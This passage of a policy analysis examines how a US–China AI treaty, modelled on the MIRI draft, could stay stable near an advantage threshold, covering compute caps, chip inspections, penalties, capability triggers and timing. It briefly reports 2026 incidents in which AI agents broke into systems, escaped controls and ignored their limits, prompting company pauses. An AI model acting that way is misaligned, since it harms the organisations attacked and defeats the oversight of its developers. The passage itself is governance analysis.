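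Companies' promises may have weakened as the reward for breaking them came closer, which would explain part of what they did. The changes between October 2024 and February 2026 fit this explanation, especially because both OpenAI and Anthropic came to allow for what their rivals might do. But both companies held back in August and September 2026, when AI was doing far more of their research than in February. If the temptation to race had simply grown with their progress, they should have been less willing to pause by then.

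Restraint may instead come from visible accidents, since most of the pauses came within weeks of a break-in or an escape from controls. OpenAI's caution over Astra is a partial exception, because the company acted on test results before the model had harmed anyone. But those results came soon after the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to tell whether they would have led to caution on their own.

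Each explanation could be right about a different threshold. The pauses concerned hacking ability and agents that ignored their limits, which threaten the company that builds them as well as everyone else. Models of a shared danger predict restraint in that case. Automated research could also give a company a lead over its rivals, and none of the announced pauses began because AI was doing too much of a company's research. OpenAI said only that rapid progress in its research had made better safeguards more urgent.

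Several other influences make the record hard to interpret:

- **Commercial pressure:** Companies need new models to win customers, but customers also avoid a supplier whose agents attack other organisations.
- **Public listings:** OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. This gave it a reason to show rapid growth and also a reason to avoid another scandal.
- **Politics:** Trump announced joint guardrails after a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Voters from both parties had also shown opposition to unlimited data centre building in the November elections.
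- **Selective reporting:** Companies announce when they pause, but they rarely announce that they considered a pause and decided against it.

None of these promises was a binding agreement between rivals. When Anthropic changed its policy, for example, it broke no deal with OpenAI, and OpenAI had no right to punish it. Companies may therefore be less likely to break an agreement with inspections and penalties than this record suggests. Restraint may also be harder than the record suggests, since a company willing to stop for two weeks might refuse to give up automated research for years.

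OpenAI's commitment to restraint would face a harder test if its systems reached the Critical level for self-improvement without first causing an accident. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, just when a lead in AI research might be most valuable. But OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to revise the rules before any of its models reached a Critical level.

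## Agreement terms meant for the period near the threshold

OpenAI can rewrite its safety rules before a model reaches the Critical level because no rival has a say in them. A treaty would remove that freedom. To last near an advantage threshold, a treaty also has to change at least one of the things that make cheating attractive there: the distance to the threshold, the other side's response time, the prize, the penalty, and what each side knows about where the threshold lies.

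### Limits set well below the suspected threshold

A low cap on training computation keeps every party further from the threshold. Scher and colleagues call their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP a best guess, chosen to leave a buffer for better algorithms. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than that, and anyone could download many of them. The draft agreement therefore also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

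Under a strict cap, the parties give up products and research they could otherwise have had. In the small model of states A and B, staying in the agreement was worth 0 to A, and cheating became the better choice for A 12 months from the threshold. Suppose a cap ten times lower would put A six months further from the threshold but make staying in the agreement worth less.

| Cost to A of the lower cap | Cheating pays within | Effect on A's safety margin |
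|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 6 months wider |
| 5 | 15.5 months | 2.5 months wider |
| 7 | 18 months | None |
| 9 | 23.5 months | 5.5 months narrower |
| 10 | Any distance | A always gains by cheating |

A stricter limit can weaken an agreement. If complying with the limit lowers A's payoff by 10, A is no worse off breaking it and being caught by B than complying.

In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary on Chinese and American cooperation, Zheng Youde (2026) argues that governments should count these forgone benefits when they judge a safety measure. He cites a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises world output by 12% to 13% by 2040 if poorer countries catch up digitally and governments adopt suitable policies. That figure covers AI as a whole, and the MIRI draft would give up only part of that gain, because people could keep using existing models, and medical AI and self-driving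 cars could get exemptions.

### Limits that tighten as algorithms improve

A fixed cap permits more capable models every year as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The table shows how fast the limits would have to fall to keep their original effect if that trend continued. The last column starts from the largest cluster that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

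| Years after signing | Training cap | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

By the third year, inspectors would have to track individual chips. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computation.

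A timetable for lowering the cap could also fall behind after a sudden advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly what two years of normal progress would achieve. To guard against such a jump, the MIRI draft would restrict training runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved methods, so a laboratory that found a better method could not legally try it at scale.

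Somebody also has to decide when to tighten the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the compute limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and either can veto the change. If A is close to the threshold and wants the old cap back, it can use its veto and the old cap will return when the 30 days end.

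Requiring both countries' consent to changes is meant to stop them from weakening the agreement under short-term pressure. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as research advances, so a veto helps whichever country wants looser limits. Under the opposite default, the cap would fall to a third of its level each year unless both governments agreed to hold it steady. A would then need B's consent to keep its room for growth. The drawback is that if research slowed, the limits would keep tightening unnecessarily until both sides agreed to stop.

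### Faster detection

Chip tracking and inspections shorten the response time. Scher and colleagues propose that states move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days, update their registers every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

A state could still hide some chips. The next table gives the MIRI team's judgement of how easy each cluster is to find and the time that cluster would need for a training run if its chips ran at half their top speed.

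| Hidden H100 chips | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Probably hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

Inspectors probably can't stop a determined state from breaking the cap, since 1,000 hidden chips could do so in under two weeks. They have a much better chance of stopping it from going far beyond the cap. If a dangerous model required 10²⁶ FLOP, those 1,000 chips would need three years to train it, and someone might reveal the project in that time. After two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, the same chips could train an equally dangerous model in about four months.

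*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. In the small model, a single method that stops breaches at a rate of 0.2 a month leaves 12 months in which cheating is worthwhile. The rates of independent methods add up, so two equally good methods would cut this period to six months, and six would cut it to two months.

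They are independent only as long as a government cannot disable several at once, for example by expelling all foreign staff. Some of the technology also does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state, and they knew of no significant progress since that estimate appeared in 2024. Until those features exist, inspectors need to visit the chips in person.

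Getting foreign inspectors into China may be difficult. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. China relies instead on legal duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. Admitting foreign inspectors would be a much larger concession than allowing independent monitors.

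States could instead ban only what they can check, as they did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. For AI, this would mean limiting large data centres but not research, so research could still bring the threshold closer each year.

### Penalties and the terms for leaving

The strongest penalty in the MIRI draft is in its article on "protective actions". A state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may use cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop.

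The article could also shorten the response time by authorising force in advance. The draft needs a provision like this because China and the United States both sit on the council, which could formally find that either had cheated only by consensus. In practice, each would have to judge the other and act alone. The article could therefore legitimise an attack based on a mistake, and its threat of force would be least believable against a nuclear power.

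A party may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state leaving to race has little reason to comply, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They mention stronger options that would lengthen breakout time. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or put important data centres in third countries. If A had to spend six months building a new cluster before it could race, B would have six more months to respond. But B might also use a switch that can disable A's data centres as a weapon in an unrelated dispute.

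Destroying existing chips and dismantling the factories that make them could stretch breakout time to a decade or more. The MIRI team decided against this because it would also end most uses of today's AI.

### Triggers tied to measured capabilities

A compute cap applies whether or not a model is dangerous. Rivals could instead agree on how to respond when tests show that a model has a certain ability, so that measurements replace some of their guesses about the threshold. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Their draft uses tests to revise the caps and lets the technical body order a pause if a monitored run produces worrying results.

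Parties have a reason to underreport. Suppose a trigger would force A to stop work worth 30, and that if A is caught hiding a test result, it must stop the work and also pay a penalty of 50. A gains by hiding the result if the chance of being caught is below 37.5%. Near the threshold, the same work might be worth 100, and the chance of being caught would have to be above about 67% to deter A. An inspection system that deters A from hiding results for years can therefore fail near the threshold, when the trigger matters most.

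The MIRI draft reduces this problem by having the technical body's own officials run the tests. A could still hide its best model. The results can also go out of date, because a better way of prompting a model may reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

Even honest parties may disagree about what the trigger should be, as Anthropic and OpenAI do about automated research. Governments face the same difficulty even with a modest measure like a warning system. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other.

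#### Red lines or graded responses

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and China cannot use the same words to justify different practices. Such red lines are easier to write than a limit on capability because they prohibit a specific act, but they don't set the point at which a state has to stop training.

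Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, argued in September 2026 that no single line can separate safe AI from unsafe AI. He proposed graded levels of response instead. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* similarly grades risks. According to Zheng, the grade depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it.

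Graded responses could reduce the temptation to hide test results. In the example above, a single trigger that stopped work worth 100 required a 67% chance of catching a cheat. If the parties divided the restriction into four steps, each stopping work worth 25 to A, a 33% chance would be enough at each step, provided the penalty stayed at 50. A would also have less reason to dispute a borderline result, and B could respond to a worrying one without treating it as a breach of the whole agreement.

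A graded system can be too slow to keep up with fast research. If automation sped up research tenfold, a project that normally took three months to reach the next level would take about nine days. The MIRI draft gives an accused state five days just to answer a first query. A graded system also needs a top level at which work stops completely, and the parties would have to define that level as carefully as a single red line.

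These proposals deal differently with not knowing where the threshold is. The MIRI draft assumes that it may be close and sets the cap below most current frontier models. Under Liu's levels, restrictions tighten as the evidence grows, so an agreement is less burdensome at the start but depends much more on honest measurement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues focus on how to verify compliance with whatever rules states choose, which either approach would need.

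### Fixed terms and scheduled reviews

States can also limit how long an agreement binds them. Barbara Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, studied a random sample of treaties and found that uncertainty about future benefits helps explain why states choose limited durations. A fixed term lets them see how an agreement works out before they renegotiate it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

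A fixed term could make an early AI agreement easier to sign, because neither side would be stuck for decades with terms that turned out badly. Both should also know more about the threshold by the time they decide whether to renew. But an expiry date lets each side reason backwards from the end of the term. In the earlier example, cheating gained a party 50 and an agreement expected to last indefinitely was worth 98. Just before the term ends, a party that cheats loses only the prospect of renewal. If renewal would be permanent, the agreement holds until the end only if each side thinks renewal is at least 51% likely.

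The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and a review conference every three years. At the historical rate, algorithms would become 27 times more efficient between conferences, which is why the draft lets officials change technical limits in the meantime. An unlimited term does not guarantee that a treaty will last. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States left that treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations.

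### A share in the gains

All the terms so far try to make a breach harder or less rewarding. Sharing the gains makes a breach less necessary, because a party that stays in the agreement receives part of what it could have won by crossing the threshold first. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a *Multinational AGI Consortium* that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. Scher and colleagues more cautiously suggest a globally monitored project as one possible condition for eventually lifting their ban.

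A joint project also brings every member close to the threshold, where one of them could copy the AI model, leave and finish the work alone. In the small model, a month before the threshold, leaving would be worth 80 to A. Two equal partners would therefore stay only if crossing together were worth at least 160 in total, while crossing alone is worth 100. This is possible if AI is worth more to countries at peace than to one that dominates the rest, but that condition is hard to meet.

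The members could lower that figure by making it harder to leave with the model. They might keep it in a facility that runs only with several governments' approval, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. This would lengthen a defector's breakout time, as long as no member had already stolen a copy.

A lack of political support is a more immediate obstacle, because the country that expects to win the AI race has the least interest in sharing the gains. VOA reports that President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China.

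### Agreeing early or waiting for clearer dangers

The strongest argument for an early agreement is that governments can lift a ban they imposed too soon but can't reverse the mistake of imposing one too late. By then, somebody may already have trained a dangerous model, in which case, Scher and colleagues point out, inspectors would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. A model that can automate research could also find better algorithms, which would help a cheat make up for a shortage of chips.

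Delay makes verification harder too. Chips spread to more places every year, and governments that come to see AI as militarily valuable may start building secret data centres. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities existed in 2025. If states sign an agreement before such facilities appear, there will be much less to uncover.

Zheng argues for patience. He thinks governments should take the 2026 break-ins by AI agents seriously and tighten control over such behaviour. But he argues that isolated breaches under test conditions do not show that AI as a whole is out of control, and so cannot justify pausing all research. Waiting would let governments aim restrictions at dangers they had observed.

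Rules written too early may also restrict the wrong thing. The MIRI draft depends on training runs needing thousands of chips, but it warns that this may be changing because newer models gain some of their ability by computing for longer when answering questions. If a different kind of AI needed far fewer chips, states would have paid for an inspection system that could not detect it.

Suppose an agreement forgoes benefits worth 1 unit a year, and crossing a danger threshold unprepared would do 100 units of harm. If the agreement is sure to work, waiting another year to start it makes sense only if the chance of crossing in that year is below 1%. If the agreement has a one in four chance of working, waiting makes sense only if the chance of crossing is below 4%. People who want to wait may therefore disagree with those who want to sign now about how close the danger is, or about whether an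 agreement signed now would hold.

American officials have mostly expressed the second doubt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank that quoted him, wants the two governments to discuss pacing anyway. The Chinese position is less settled than his remark implies. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion. The article did not call for a slowdown.

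Waiting can also make a deal harder to reach. Bas and Coe found that nuclear deals were most likely either early or late in a programme, so governments that miss the early opportunity may not get another until one of them is close to the threshold.

A compromise is to build the means of inspection now and agree on limits later. Scher and colleagues sketch such a path as a scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, give advance notice of large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. They would negotiate a cap only in the third stage.

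The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would belong to the second stage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks to go further and lead to some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a dialogue about reducing risk into an arms control negotiation.

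The scenario sets no dates for moving from one stage to the next. A government that expected to win could therefore stay in the second stage, where it shares information but gives up no capability, until the threshold was close. To prevent this, the two sides could agree at the start that a particular test result would commit them to a temporary cap while they negotiated a permanent one. They would have to choose the test before either knew which side would reach that result first.
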